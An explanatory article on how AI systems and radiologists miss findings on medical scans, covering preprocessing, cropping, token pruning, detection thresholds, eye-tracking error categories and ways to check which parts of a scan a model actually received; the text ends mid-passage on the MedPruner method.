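# Checking which parts of a medical scan an AI system did not examine

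## How AI systems read scans and how findings are missed

An AI system for radiology takes a medical scan as input and returns a score, a set of marked locations or a written report. Like a human reader, it sometimes misses disease that is visible in the images. Researchers have several ways to check whether the system examined the part of the scan where the disease appears. They can review records of which images it received, generate heatmaps, test it with part of the image hidden, count errors by location, or search for findings absent from its report. Interpreting the results requires knowing what happens to a scan between the scanner and the system's answer.

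### Radiographs and CT volumes

To make a conventional X-ray image, or radiograph, X-rays are sent through the body and a detector on the far side records what comes out. Tissues absorb the X-rays to different degrees. The image is a two-dimensional projection, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's explainer *What is Computed Tomography?*. Everything along the path of a ray lands on the same spot. *Automated chest X-ray disease screening* points out that a nodule, a small rounded growth in the lung, can therefore be hidden behind the heart or a rib.

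Computed tomography (CT) avoids most of this overlap. The X-ray source circles the patient, and a computer reconstructs cross-sections called slices from the measurements. Each slice represents 1 to 10 millimetres of tissue, and the computer can stack the slices into a three-dimensional image, according to *Computed Tomography* (2022), a fact sheet from NIBIB, a US research institute for medical imaging. The smallest element of the stack is a voxel, which stores a single number for a tiny box of tissue.

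That number is a density in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale on which water is 0 and air is −1000. StatPearls (2026), an online medical reference, puts fat at about −50, blood at 30 to 45, and bone at up to 1000, with the densest bone reaching 2000. A CT file can hold 4096 different values per voxel, but an ordinary screen shows only about 256 greys, so the viewing software spreads a chosen range of HU, called the display window, over the available greys. Everything below the range appears black and everything above it white. In an example from *A review of visualization techniques of post-mortem computed tomography data*, material blocking a dead person's airway is visible in the lung window but not in the other three windows.

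### Classifiers, detectors and report writers

A classifier gives one score per disease for the whole scan, without giving a location. CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CTs that many groups use to train and test models, has labels for 18 abnormalities, so a classifier built for it returns 18 scores.

A detector marks the location of each suspected lesion with a point, a box or an outline, and usually gives a confidence score. Hospitals already use detectors for lung nodules, and figures for two commercial ones appear below.

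A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text, such as a radiology report. In the United States, the FDA has given several products that draft reports its "breakthrough" designation, which is meant to ease development and review but does not permit sale. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists Cognita Chest X-Ray (March 2026) and Aidoc's First Read (June), both for chest X-rays. A third company, Harrison.ai, announced its own designation in November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

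*Volumetric Radiology AI in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 200 publications, describes the basic design shared by VLMs for CT and other volumetric scans. An image encoder turns the scan into visual tokens, vectors that each represent one patch of the image. An interface then selects, compresses or translates the tokens for a language model, which writes the answer. The systems differ most in whether the encoder receives a few selected slices, an ordered sequence of slices, the whole volume or a mixture. In every case, the language model can reason only over the tokens that reach it. Ye and colleagues single out compression as a delicate step because it has to reduce thousands of tokens without erasing a small finding. They also describe agentic systems, in which a model picks regions, calls measuring tools and gathers evidence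 over several steps before it answers.

### One scan, from scanner to report

Take an invented example in which a 60-year-old man has a chest CT that continues down through the abdomen, and there is a solid 6 mm nodule near the top of his right lung. *NV-Reason-CT* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the pipeline of a VLM of the same name, from the chip company Nvidia and several hospitals and universities, in enough detail to follow the scan through it step by step.

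Someone first has to choose which series the AI system will read. The scanner's computer can reconstruct several volumes from one set of measurements, with thicker or thinner slices and sharper or smoother detail; in CT-RATE, 25,692 studies correspond to 50,188 volumes. The choice affects what a system finds. *Performance of a deep-learning-based lung nodule detection system* reports that one detector found 150 of 188 nodules on 5 mm slices, 172 on 1 mm slices and 163 on 0.25 mm slices. The extra detections on thinner slices came with more false alarms.

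The software then resizes the volume so that every voxel is a cube 2 mm on a side. The man's nodule is now three voxels across and contains about 14 of them.

The software then crops the scan to the size NV-Reason-CT accepts, a cube of 192 voxels (384 mm) per side, which is too short to cover the chest and abdomen together. To place the cube, the software looks for large pockets of air enclosed by the body, treats them as lungs if they total at least 250 millilitres, and centres the cube on them along the length of the body. If it cannot find the lungs, it uses a fixed crop aligned with an edge of the volume. Myronenko and colleagues warn that the procedure can misplace the crop.

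Inside the cube, the software clips densities to the range from −1000 to 1000 HU and divides them by 1000. This resembles a very wide display window, except that the model receives numbers instead of shades of grey.

The encoder divides the cube into patches of 8 × 8 × 8 voxels, each 16 mm on a side. There are 24 patches in each direction, or 13,824 in all, and each becomes one visual token. If the nodule falls within a single patch, it fills less than 3 percent of that patch. NV-Reason-CT passes all 13,824 tokens to its language model. Other systems use fewer tokens. For example, CT-CHAT, an earlier chest CT model, condenses the scan to 256.

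The developers then score a finding by asking the model whether it is present and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first word of the answer. This gives a score between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.5, a finding that scores higher counts as present.

The model writes its report in a separate run. It produces the findings and a short impression, then a list of the abnormalities it has named, and the scores do not affect what it includes. In some other systems, the text depends on the scores. CT-AGRG, for example, runs a classifier and then writes one sentence for each disease that passes its threshold, so a disease below its threshold cannot appear in the report.

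### Recall and false positives

Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of true lesions that a system reports. If 20 patients have 40 nodules between them and a detector makes 50 marks, 32 of which fall on nodules, its recall is 32/40, or 80 percent. The other 18 marks, which fall on something else, such as a blood vessel, are false positives, or 0.9 per patient. The 8 nodules without a mark are false negatives. If the operator lowers the threshold, the detector might find 36 nodules and make 60 wrong marks, raising recall to 90 percent and false positives to 3 per patient.

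Recall alone therefore means little, because a system that marked everything would score 100 percent. One remedy is to limit false positives in advance. *ReVision3D* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared models that look for liver and kidney lesions by their recall at no more than half a false positive per patient. The cut-off alone can make a large difference. Myronenko and colleagues cite AnyMC3D, a classifier that combines ten models. It scored 0.646 on F1 (a measure that combines recall with the share of positive answers that are right) after its developers calibrated it for each disease, and 0.426 without that calibration.

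In *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists*, Watanabe, Morisaka and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial detectors and two radiologists on ordinary hospital chest CTs from 102 patients with known or suspected lung cancer. The patients had 353 nodules and masses in total. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates.

| Reader | Recall | False positives per scan | Nodules missed | False marks in all |
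|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A | 90.4% | 1.61 | 34 | 164 |
| Radiologist B | 94.3% | 3.56 | 20 | 363 |
| Fujifilm detector | 89.2% | 5.28 | 38 | 539 |
| Plusman detector | 80.2% | 7.97 | 70 | 813 |

Six of the patients accounted for 138 of the nodules, so these recall figures lean heavily on a few crowded scans.

The Fujifilm detector's 539 false marks are a nuisance, but a radiologist can go to each one, see that it is a branching vessel, for example, and dismiss it. The detector's output doesn't show where the 38 misses are, because it looks the same around a missed nodule as around healthy lung. Watanabe and colleagues needed two more radiologists to count them. The first, with 10 years' experience, listed the nodules. The second, with 19 years' experience, reviewed that list using the clinical and pathology reports and everything that the two readers and both detectors had marked.

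Hospitals rarely have that kind of answer key. Among the radiologists interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, a fairly common method was to compare the AI's results with the radiologists' reports afterwards, and ten participants did not monitor their systems at all. The comparison reveals a finding the AI missed only if the radiologist caught it. If a hospital lets software clear "normal" chest X-rays without a radiologist, there is no report to compare, and *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists report a random sample of the cleared images instead.

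### Four questions about one missed nodule

Now suppose that the system's report on the 60-year-old man mentions no nodule, and that a radiologist who rereads the scan finds it.

The model may never have received the part of the scan containing the nodule. If the software failed to find the lungs and placed the cube too low, the top of the right lung fell outside the cube and none of the nodule's 14 voxels reached the encoder. The usual term for this is that the region was "not exposed". In that case, a model better at recognizing nodules would still have missed this one.

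Even if the cube included the nodule, the model may have processed the patch containing it without computing anything that distinguished the nodule from normal lung. A small nodule looks much like a vessel in cross-section and takes up only a small part of one patch among thousands.

A missed finding may have been detected and then discarded. A score of 0.41 would show that the model had detected something, and a threshold of 0.5 would have removed it. Detectors also have other filters. Lee and colleagues' detector for abdominal CT reads slices 5 mm apart and counts how many show the same finding. A 6 mm nodule crosses one or two of these slices, so a rule that requires three would normally discard it.

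Models sometimes recognise a nodule but leave it out of the report. In *Decompose and Describe*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested five medical VLMs on the same CT scans in two ways, first asking a yes-or-no question about each disease and then asking for a full report. All five did better on the questions. HuluMed-7B had the widest gap in recall, with 87.2 percent on the questions and 15.4 percent in the reports. This is partly because it tended to answer yes, and only a third of its positive answers were right, compared with about half of the findings in its reports. Even so, its F1 score, which accounts for these false positives, dropped from 46.3 percent on the questions to 21.3 percent in the reports.

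The right fix depends on why the nodule was missed. A better crop helps if the cube cut off the nodule, but not if the model mistook it for a vessel. Lowering the score threshold helps only if the model gave the nodule a score.

People often skip these distinctions and say that the model "did not look there". For a radiologist, the phrase describes where the eyes pointed, which a camera can record. NV-Reason-CT runs every patch in the cube through the same encoder, whether or not the patch affects the answer. For such a model, the phrase might mean that the region never reached it, that a heatmap is dark at that spot, that erasing the nodule would not have changed the answer, or that the report does not mention the region. Any of these can be true while another is false. For example, a heatmap could be bright over the man's nodule and the model could still answer no. The phrase comes closest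 to its everyday sense with an agentic system that requests slices one at a time, because the log of its requests lists every slice it opened.

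## What "unexamined" means when a radiologist reads

Radiologists, like other people, are poor at remembering where they looked. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places where they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked. Research on missed findings therefore relies on eye trackers, which shine invisible light on the eye and calculate the direction of gaze from its reflection. The eyes move in jumps and rest briefly between them. Others can use a record of these rests, called fixations, to check a claim that a radiologist did not look at part of a scan.

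### Search, recognition and decision errors

In the 1970s Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and their colleagues recorded radiologists' eye movements as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. To find out why readers missed nodules that were visible on the film, they sorted the misses by where the readers had looked and for how long. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) describes the rule. A miss was a search error if the reader never fixated within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, a recognition error if the reader fixated there for less than 600 milliseconds, and a decision error if the reader fixated there for longer. The degrees are angles measured at the eye, so at a viewing distance of 70 cm, 2.8 degrees is about 3.4 cm on the film.

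The time limit rests on Kundel and Nodine's assumption that after a short fixation, the reader had not separated the nodule from the ribs and vessels around it. After a long one, they assumed, the reader had noticed something and decided that it was not a nodule.

About 30 percent of the misses were search errors, 25 percent were recognition errors and 45 percent were decision errors. Readers had therefore looked near about 70 percent of the nodules they failed to report.

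The share of each type of error varies with the type of image. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, a review by Williams and Drew (2019), cites a chest CT study that found relatively few decision errors and a study of virtual flights through the colon that found almost no search errors. The review also points out that a CT reader can make a search error either by looking elsewhere on the slice that shows the lesion or by never opening that slice. Kundel's scheme calls both search errors, although a log of the slices displayed would be enough to tell them apart.

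### How much of the lung a reader covers

A radiologist can detect a nodule slightly to one side of where they are looking. The useful field of view is the area in which they can do this without moving their eyes again. Coverage is the share of an organ that the useful field of view has swept by the end of the reading.

Williams and Drew (2017), in *Distraction in diagnostic radiology*, calculated coverage slice by slice. Their software showed the lung in each CT slice as white on a black background, then painted a black disc over every point where the reader's gaze had rested while that slice was on the screen. Coverage was the share of white pixels that turned black. The readers, students with no medical training, covered 40 to 42 percent of the lung and found 70 percent of the nodules.

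The discs were 2.5 degrees across. Studies of flat X-rays had commonly used 5 degrees, but Williams and Drew chose a smaller figure because the useful field shrinks as images become more complex, and because novices may take in less at a glance. Disc size greatly affects the measured coverage. Suppose the lungs on one slice fill 250 square degrees and a reader makes eight well-separated fixations on them. Discs 2.5 degrees wide would cover 16 percent of the lung, while discs 5 degrees wide would cover 63 percent.

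Published figures for chest CT vary about as widely. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* (Van De Luecht and Reed, 2021), a review of 25 eye-tracking studies, found coverage from 26.7 to 69 percent. Differences in the assumed width probably explain part of the gap, but the readers and scans also differed.

No single width would be right for every nodule, because the distance at which readers notice a nodule depends on its size and on how cluttered the lung is around it (Rubin, Tall and colleagues, *Perception of Lesions in the Gaze Cone Periphery*, 2010). Wu and Wolfe advise caution with any absolute figure for coverage, and put more trust in comparisons that use the same width throughout. One such comparison comes from *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025), a pilot with three radiologists and 180 chest X-rays. The readers'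 coverage of the lungs rose by 10.5 percent when the screen showed boxes around suspected lesions.

The figure of 26.7 percent comes from *Characterizing search, recognition, and decision in the detection of lung nodules* (Rubin, Roos and colleagues, 2015). The researchers inserted 157 artificial nodules, each 5 mm wide, at random places in 40 chest CTs and tracked the gaze of 13 radiologists as they read the scans. A reading took 3 minutes and 16 seconds on average. The researchers counted any part of the lung within 50 pixels, or about 3 cm, of a gaze point as searched. Of 992 correct detections, 990 were of nodules inside that volume, so the 50-pixel limit worked well for these small nodules.

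According to Rubin (2015), in *Lung Nodule and Cancer Detection in CT Screening*, an average of 25 percent of all nodules, whether found or missed, lay outside the searched volume. Readers marked 65 percent of the nodules inside that volume. These figures imply that about half the misses were search errors, a larger share than Kundel found on X-rays.

Readers varied widely around the average. One radiologist's gaze came near 100 of the 157 nodules, and the radiologist marked 47 of those. The other 57 nodules were outside the searched volume, and 53 were inside it but unmarked. Another reader's gaze came near 124 nodules, and this reader marked 103, leaving 33 outside the searched volume and 21 inside it but unmarked. Advice to search more widely would address most of the second reader's misses but only about half of the first reader's.

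Search style matters as well. Trafton Drew and colleagues watched 24 radiologists look for nodules on chest CT and divided them into "drillers" and "scanners". Drillers keep their eyes on one part of the lung while they scroll quickly through the slices, then move to another part. Scanners look over most of a slice before going on to the next. Van De Luecht and Reed give search-error rates of 60 percent for scanners and 30 percent for drillers, and Rubin gives recall as 48 percent for scanners and 60 percent for drillers. But the drillers also read more chest CTs each week, and the study was too small to separate the effect of practice from that of technique. Williams and Drew reported in a 2019 review that drillers were no more accurate than scanners on CT of the abdomen and pelvis.

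Higher coverage does not guarantee better reading. Among Rubin's 13 radiologists, those who searched more of the lung tended to find more nodules (a correlation of 0.62). But *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) cites experiments in which students learned to inspect chest X-rays in a fixed order. The trained students looked at more of each image than untrained students but read it no more accurately. Experts often look at less of an image than beginners do because they have learned which parts seldom matter, so low coverage may reflect either carelessness or expertise.

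### Showing readers where their eyes had lingered

When a reader looks at a spot for a long time and leaves it unmarked, they may have missed something. Van De Luecht and Reed report that on chest X-rays, readers made 50 to 80 percent of their correct decisions to pass over healthy tissue within a second. They looked at the nodules they fixated but missed for an average of 3.1 seconds. In one study, every time readers looked at a spot for more than three seconds and reported nothing, they were wrong.

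Kundel, Nodine and Elizabeth Krupinski applied this in 1990 by showing radiologists where their gaze had dwelt on a chest X-ray and letting them read the image again. Van De Luecht and Reed report that overall performance improved by 16 percent. This feedback can help readers recognize a nodule they looked at and dismissed. It can't help with search errors, because there is no dwell time to display for a place the reader never looked at.

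Telling people only where they have looked seems to help less. Wu and Wolfe cite two experiments from 2017 in which such feedback did not improve visual search. They also warn against a system that would make a radiologist look directly at every part of an image before moving on, because some parts do not need it. Rubin wrote in 2015 that nobody had yet reported a trial of gaze feedback for CT.

More recently, researchers have looked for signals that radiologists give without being aware of them. Gregory DiGirolamo of the College of the Holy Cross and colleagues found that radiologists' eyes linger on nodules they fail to report and that their pupils widen, according to Popular Science. DiGirolamo plans to train AI models on these reactions.

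### CoRaX, an AI second reader that uses gaze

*Enhancing Radiological Diagnosis* (Awasthi, Le and colleagues, 2024) describes CoRaX, an AI system designed to run after a radiologist has finished with a chest X-ray. It takes the image, the report and a video of the radiologist's fixations. One module searches the image for abnormalities missing from the report. Another estimates when in the recording the radiologist was looking at the relevant area, and the system highlights that area for a second look.

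To test CoRaX, Awasthi and colleagues took 271 X-rays with 332 reported findings and deleted or negated 93 of them. CoRaX identified 71 of the 93 and raised 9 false alarms. It caught all 10 enlarged hearts but only 14 of 23 cases of atelectasis, in which part of the lung has collapsed.

The radiologists had seen and reported all 93 findings, and the researchers then removed them from the text to simulate misses. The eye movements therefore came from successful readings, and may be quite different from those of a radiologist who overlooks a finding. The gaze recording also contributes less than the design suggests. It supplies the location, but Awasthi and colleagues attribute the correction rate largely to the image classifier. Because the areas CoRaX highlights come from the radiologist's own fixations, it is of little use for search errors, and its developers aimed it at recognition and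 decision errors.

Some of the same researchers dropped gaze from their next system, RADAR. *Beyond the First Read* (Vutukuri, Awasthi and colleagues, 2025) explains that gaze data and disease labels differ too much from one radiologist to another. RADAR runs a detector over the X-ray and flags each box that does not overlap any box the radiologist drew. It can therefore point to places the radiologist never looked at, but it does not flag a missed lesion if the detector's box overlaps at all with the radiologist's box for something else. In a test that again used deleted findings, it recovered 78 percent of them, but 56 percent of the regions it flagged were false alarms. These tests do not show that either system can catch mistakes radiologists actually made.

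### Problems with the three categories

The time limits are partly a matter of convention. Kundel and Nodine used 0.6 seconds. Waite and colleagues give a range of 0.5 to 1 second, depending on the type of image. *Understanding Search and Decision Errors in Liver Metastasis Detection* (Mondal, Carter and colleagues, 2026) used 2 seconds and counted any miss after a shorter look as a search error. Suppose a radiologist also missed the 6 mm nodule in the 60-year-old man's right lung, after looking at it for 0.7 seconds. That would be a decision error by Kundel and Nodine's limit, a recognition error by the 1-second limit at the top of Waite and colleagues' range, and a search error by Mondal and colleagues' limit.

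Mondal and colleagues measured how much the choice of time limit matters. They pooled the eye movements of 56 readers on 40 abdominal CTs and classified 75 liver metastases by the kind of error readers made most often on each. With a two-second limit, search errors were more common for 37 metastases and decision errors for 38. With a one-second limit, 7 of the 37 moved to the decision-error group.

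They then asked whether a lower radiation dose, which makes images noisier, affects the two groups differently. Ten other radiologists had read the same scans at the routine dose and at a simulated dose 40 percent lower. At the lower dose, the miss rate rose from 22 to 32 percent for metastases prone to search errors, and from 8 to 10 percent for those prone to decision errors. The second rise could be chance. But a statistical test showed no clear difference between the groups in the effect of dose, and with the limit at one second the two effects were nearly the same size. A clear difference would have been good evidence that the categories reflect something real, since noise ought to hamper search more than judgement.

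The viewing-time cutoff between recognition errors and decision errors may not mark a real difference in the reader's mind. Williams and Drew's 2019 review describes an analysis by Matthew Cain and colleagues of thousands of searches in a laboratory task. The cutoff that best fitted the data was about a quarter of the one usual in radiology, and even with that cutoff they found little sign of two distinct kinds of error. The data fitted a model in which evidence builds up gradually during a fixation until the viewer has enough to decide. In that model, the two errors differ only in how far the process had got.

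The location of a reader's gaze is also uncertain. Mondal and colleagues' eye tracker was typically accurate to about 15 mm in the body, more than twice the width of the man's nodule. It could show that a reader looked near such a nodule, but not whether they looked at the nodule or at the vessel beside it.

Radiologists also take in information from places they have not looked at directly. Kundel and Nodine showed them chest X-rays for 200 milliseconds, too briefly to move their eyes, and they still classified about 70 percent correctly. Rubin's CT experiment suggests the same ability less directly. The radiologists searched 27 percent of the lung, but that volume contained 75 percent of the nodules. Something at the edge of vision seems likely to have drawn their eyes towards many of them. Wu and Wolfe credit knowing where not to look, but that can hardly explain the whole result, because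 the researchers had placed the nodules at random. In AuntMinnie's *Gaze tracking uncovers nodule detection patterns*, Rubin said that radiologists varied remarkably in how well they detected nodules with their peripheral vision and in how often they missed one at the centre of their gaze.

Readers can also look straight at something without registering it. Drew and colleagues put a picture of a gorilla across five slices of the last chest CT in their experiment. Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not notice it, although their eyes rested on it for a third of a second on average. Radiologists have objected that a gorilla is not a realistic finding, but readers miss real disease in a similar way when they have already found something else.

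A subsequent search miss is an abnormality that a reader misses after finding another one. On medical images, most of these misses are not search errors, in which the reader never looks at the abnormality. The older name, "satisfaction of search", came from the idea that readers stop looking once they have found one abnormality, which would make the misses search errors. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) cites a chest X-ray study in which readers had looked directly at about 90 percent of the targets they missed. In laboratory searches for a letter T among Ls, about half the misses are search errors. One reason for the difference may be that radiologists know where disease tends to appear, whereas the letters are in random places.

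Radiologists may consider some of these findings and then decide not to report them. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum and Krupinski added nodules to chest X-rays that already showed other abnormalities. The readers spent as long on the images as they did without the nodules and could tell abnormal from normal just as well, but they were more reluctant to report the other abnormalities. Eye tracking would not reveal a gap in such a reading, and the remedy would be a lower threshold for reporting.

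### What carries over to a model

For NV-Reason-CT, checking whether a region fell inside the cropped cube is equivalent to checking whether a radiologist ever opened a slice. The crop's coordinates show exactly which regions were included, so there is no need to assume a width for the visual field, as there is with eye tracking.

Coverage in the radiologist's sense is not a useful measure for NV-Reason-CT. Human vision is sharp only at the centre, so a radiologist has to move their eyes across the scan and may run out of time before seeing all of it in detail. The model receives the whole cube at one resolution, so its coverage is 100 percent on every scan, including those on which it misses a nodule.

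The model also has nothing like dwell time, because the encoder treats every patch alike. The nearest equivalent to a radiologist looking at a spot for a long time and then dismissing it is a score just under the threshold. The model's misses therefore have to be classified as not shown, not detected or discarded by inputs and scores instead of viewing time. As with Kundel's scheme, one weakness is that somebody has to choose the cut-off, and moving it changes how some misses are classified.

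*Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026) describes GazeX, a VLM trained on radiologists' eye movements as well as their reports. It writes findings and also predicts where radiologists would look. Judged against the majority view of a group of radiologists, it came close to three of them in the number of correct findings and surpassed a fourth. Unlike a radiologist's gaze record, which is measured during the reading, GazeX's gaze map is a prediction that it learned to make, like the words of its report. The map can match the experts' eye movements closely even if the model based its findings on other parts of the image.

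## Parts of the scan that never reach the model

A region of a scan is exposed if at least one of the model's input views included its image data. A view can be a whole volume, a cropped block, a single slice or an enlarged detail. After a miss, it makes sense to check exposure first, because a model cannot recognise a nodule it never received. Exposure does not guarantee detection, since a model can still miss a nodule it received in full.

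Whether a lesion reached the model is the easiest thing to check, because it depends on geometry. Lee and colleagues count a lesion as exposed if a slice given to the model cuts the lesion or passes within 5 mm of it. Anyone with the slice positions and a reference mask (an expert's outline of the lesion) can work this out without running the model.

### Anatomy outside the scan, and the wrong series

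Some parts of the body are missed at the scanner. The operator sets the start and end of a CT on a preview image, and if that range doesn't cover the whole lung, the missing strip won't be in any file.

*MedImageOSWorld* (Long, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of loss with AI agents that operated simulated CT, MRI and ultrasound consoles. The patients were digital models, so the researchers knew where every organ lay and could calculate what fraction of the target fell inside the acquired volume. They ignored the range the agent had requested and whether it had pressed the button to finish. The best open-weight agent completed 74.5 percent of the workflow on average but fully succeeded in only 25 percent of its attempts. On CT, no open-weight agent succeeded more than 1.5 percent of the time. Trained human operators presumably do far better, but it makes sense to measure the coverage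 of their scans from the acquired images too, rather than from the request form or the protocol name.

Real patients have no digital model to show the part of an organ that lies outside the images, and software cannot outline that part. The best available warning that a lung may be cut off is that it runs into the first or last slice.

The software may receive only part of a complete scan, because the series in a study do not all cover the same anatomy. The 60-year-old man's CT covered his chest and abdomen, and the scanner might have stored a separate series for each. An abdominal series usually includes the bases of the lungs, so software that received it by mistake would find some lung and return a normal-looking result without receiving the nodule near the top of the lungs. NV-Reason-CT's test for lungs would not necessarily catch the mistake, since the bases alone can hold the 250 millilitres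 of air it requires. Each series has its own identifier in the file header, so a log that stores the identifier shows which series the software received.

### Crops and organ masks

Many systems crop the scan to one organ before they analyse it. Lee and colleagues' software takes the outline of the liver or kidney from a separate segmentation program and draws a box around it. It adds 15 mm on every side to allow for small errors in the outline.

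When a model takes in a block of fixed size, the same block has to fit patients of every height. Glöckler and Ropinski (2026) used a block 300 mm tall for the chest CTs in *XGLASS*, and excluded 1,064 of 3,142 scans because either the scan was shorter than the block or the chest was taller than it. A hospital cannot exclude patients for this reason, so its software has to pad the scan, shrink it or cut some of it off.

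A mask that follows the outline of the organ exactly is riskier than a box. The oldest way to make one for the lungs is by density. Healthy lung is mostly air, so a program can keep every voxel below a threshold, such as −500 HU, and then remove the air outside the body. A solid nodule is about as dense as muscle, so the threshold excludes it. If lung surrounds the nodule, the mask has a hole that the program can find and fill. But a nodule that touches the pleura, the membrane that lines the lung and the chest wall, merges with the chest wall, and the edge of the mask bends inwards around it without leaving a hole. Any later step that searches only inside the mask never receives the nodule.

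*SIFT-GVF-based lung edge correction method for correcting the lung region* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2023) states that 5 to 17 percent of lung nodules are lost when software segments the lungs. Papers on lung segmentation often repeat this range. Li and colleagues took it from *Automated lung segmentation for thoracic CT* (Armato and Sensakovic, 2004, *Academic Radiology*), so it describes software from more than twenty years ago, not masks drawn by a modern neural network.

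The range of 5 to 17 percent is also a share of all lung nodules, so it understates the loss among those touching the pleura. If a fifth of the nodules touched the pleura and all the losses were among them, the mask would have cut off 25 to 85 percent of the pleural nodules.

A common way to repair the dent is to roll an imaginary ball along the edge of the lung and fill any hollow too narrow for the ball to enter. Li and colleagues instead look for abrupt bends in the edge and redraw them as smooth curves. On scans from 35 people with pleural nodules, their method restored 98.2 percent of the area that an expert had restored by hand, compared with 81.4 to 88.9 percent for three sizes of ball. It also added 4 percent too much, but including a little extra chest wall does less harm than leaving out a nodule.

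Repairing the edge does not help much when disease has changed the lung itself. Pneumonia or fluid can make a large part of a lung as dense as muscle, so a density threshold leaves out the part that needs attention.

Some systems apply the mask after detection. *CT-Navigator* (Fu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent with a tool for measuring lung nodules. The tool runs a detector on the chest CT and then deletes every candidate outside a lung mask. If a faulty mask removes a pleural nodule at this stage, the nodule reached the detector and the software discarded a correct detection. The mask needs the same repair whether it is applied before or after detection, but a record of what reached the detector would reveal the loss only if the mask was applied before. Some commercial nodule detectors also miss nodules at the pleura, and their output does not show whether a mask is the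 cause.

### Shrinking the image

Many image models accept only a small square input. The network in XGLASS, for example, takes 224 × 224 pixels. On a chest radiograph 430 mm and 3,000 pixels wide, a 6 mm nodule spans 42 pixels. If software shrinks the image to 224 pixels wide, each pixel covers 430/224 = 1.9 mm, and the nodule spans about three pixels. Its area falls from about 1,400 pixels to 8.

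Thin structures lose more contrast. When air leaks into the chest and a lung partly collapses, the edge of the lung can appear on a radiograph as a fine line. If the line is half a millimetre wide, averaging it over a 1.9 mm pixel leaves about a quarter of its contrast.

The definition still counts the nodule and the line as exposed, because their image data reached the model in some form. A record with only a yes or no for each region would therefore describe the shrunken radiograph as fully covered. The record should also give the millimetres per pixel, so that a reader can judge whether a finding of a given size could have remained visible after the shrinking.

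The record should also include the range of densities, for the same reason. Lee and colleagues prepare their abdominal slices with a display window from −160 to 240 HU, which suits the liver. Air-filled lung lies entirely below that window, so the lung bases appear as flat black shapes.

More pixels do not always help. Lee and colleagues doubled the resolution of their slices and gained little, but they counted only lesions of at least 1 mL, which are much larger than a 6 mm nodule.

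### Gaps between slices

Models built for ordinary two-dimensional pictures often receive a sample of slices instead of the whole volume. If the slices are evenly spaced, a short calculation gives the chance that a lesion falls between them.

If the slices are *s* mm apart and the lesion is *L* mm tall, some slice must cut the lesion when *L* is at least *s*. When *L* is smaller, whether a slice cuts the lesion depends on where it lies, and *L* mm out of every *s* mm of possible positions put it across a slice. The probability of a cut is therefore min(1, *L*/*s*).

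Lee and colleagues' rule also accepts a slice that passes close to the lesion. Accepting slices within *t* mm is equivalent to extending the lesion by *t* mm at each end, so the probability becomes min(1, (*L* + 2*t*)/*s*).

Eight evenly spaced slices through a block of liver 160 mm tall are 20 mm apart, and four are 40 mm apart. A spherical lesion of 1 mL is 12.4 mm across, so it can lie entirely between slices in either case.

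| Gap between slices | Chance that a slice cuts the lesion (*t* = 0) | Chance that a slice passes within 5 mm (*t* = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mm | 62% | 100% |
| 40 mm | 31% | 56% |

With eight slices, the 5 mm allowance raises a 62 percent chance to 100 percent. Lee and colleagues report that eight slices exposed every liver lesion of at least 1 mL in their test patients and that four slices exposed 83 percent. Both figures depend on the allowance and include lesions of more than 100 mL, which are hard to miss at any spacing. Lee and colleagues caution that a slice within 5 mm of a small lesion may show only its edge, but a thin slice 4 mm beyond the lesion would show none of it.

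A slice that cuts the lesion may clip only the top. If the cross-section must be at least half as wide as the lesion, the slice has to pass through the middle 87 percent of the lesion's height. Under this rule, the chances for the 1 mL sphere fall to 54 percent at 20 mm and 27 percent at 40 mm. Two people could put exposure at 54 or 100 percent for the same eight slices by using different rules, so any published figure should be reported with its rule.

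Software can also pick the slices instead of spacing them evenly. XGLASS does this for chest CT with heatmaps of where radiologists looked on chest X-rays while they talked about a given disease. It flattens the CT into a front view, lays the heatmap for the disease over it, and predicts how relevant each of 240 slices is. Glöckler and Ropinski found that the ten top-ranked slices included at least one showing the finding in 56 percent of cases. In the other 44 percent, a model given only those ten slices would have received none that showed the finding. Ten random slices did almost as well, at 49 percent, perhaps because they are more spread out than the top-ranked slices, which tend to be neighbours.

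In a second test, results were better with lower coverage. Glöckler and Ropinski had a VLM judge slices one at a time, first all 240 and then only the 30 that XGLASS ranked highest. F1 was 11.3 percentage points higher with the 30. Each extra slice is another opportunity for a false alarm, so showing an unreliable model the whole scan can make its results worse.

### Token pruning

Even when every slice enters the encoder, parts of the scan can be lost before they reach the language model. The language model needs more time and memory as the number of visual tokens grows, so some developers prune tokens. *CARVE* (Yi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 10,367 tokens for just 32 slices in the medical VLM Hulu-Med-7B.

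*MedPruner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) prunes a scan in two stages. First, it keeps the first slice and compares each following slice with it, pixel by pixel, dropping those whose average difference is below 0.05. When a slice exceeds that threshold, MedPruner keeps it and compares later slices with it instead. Second, it ranks the tokens of each remaining slice by how much attention they receive inside the image encoder. It keeps the highest-ranked tokens until they account for 90 percent of the total attention, and merges the rest into a few summary tokens.

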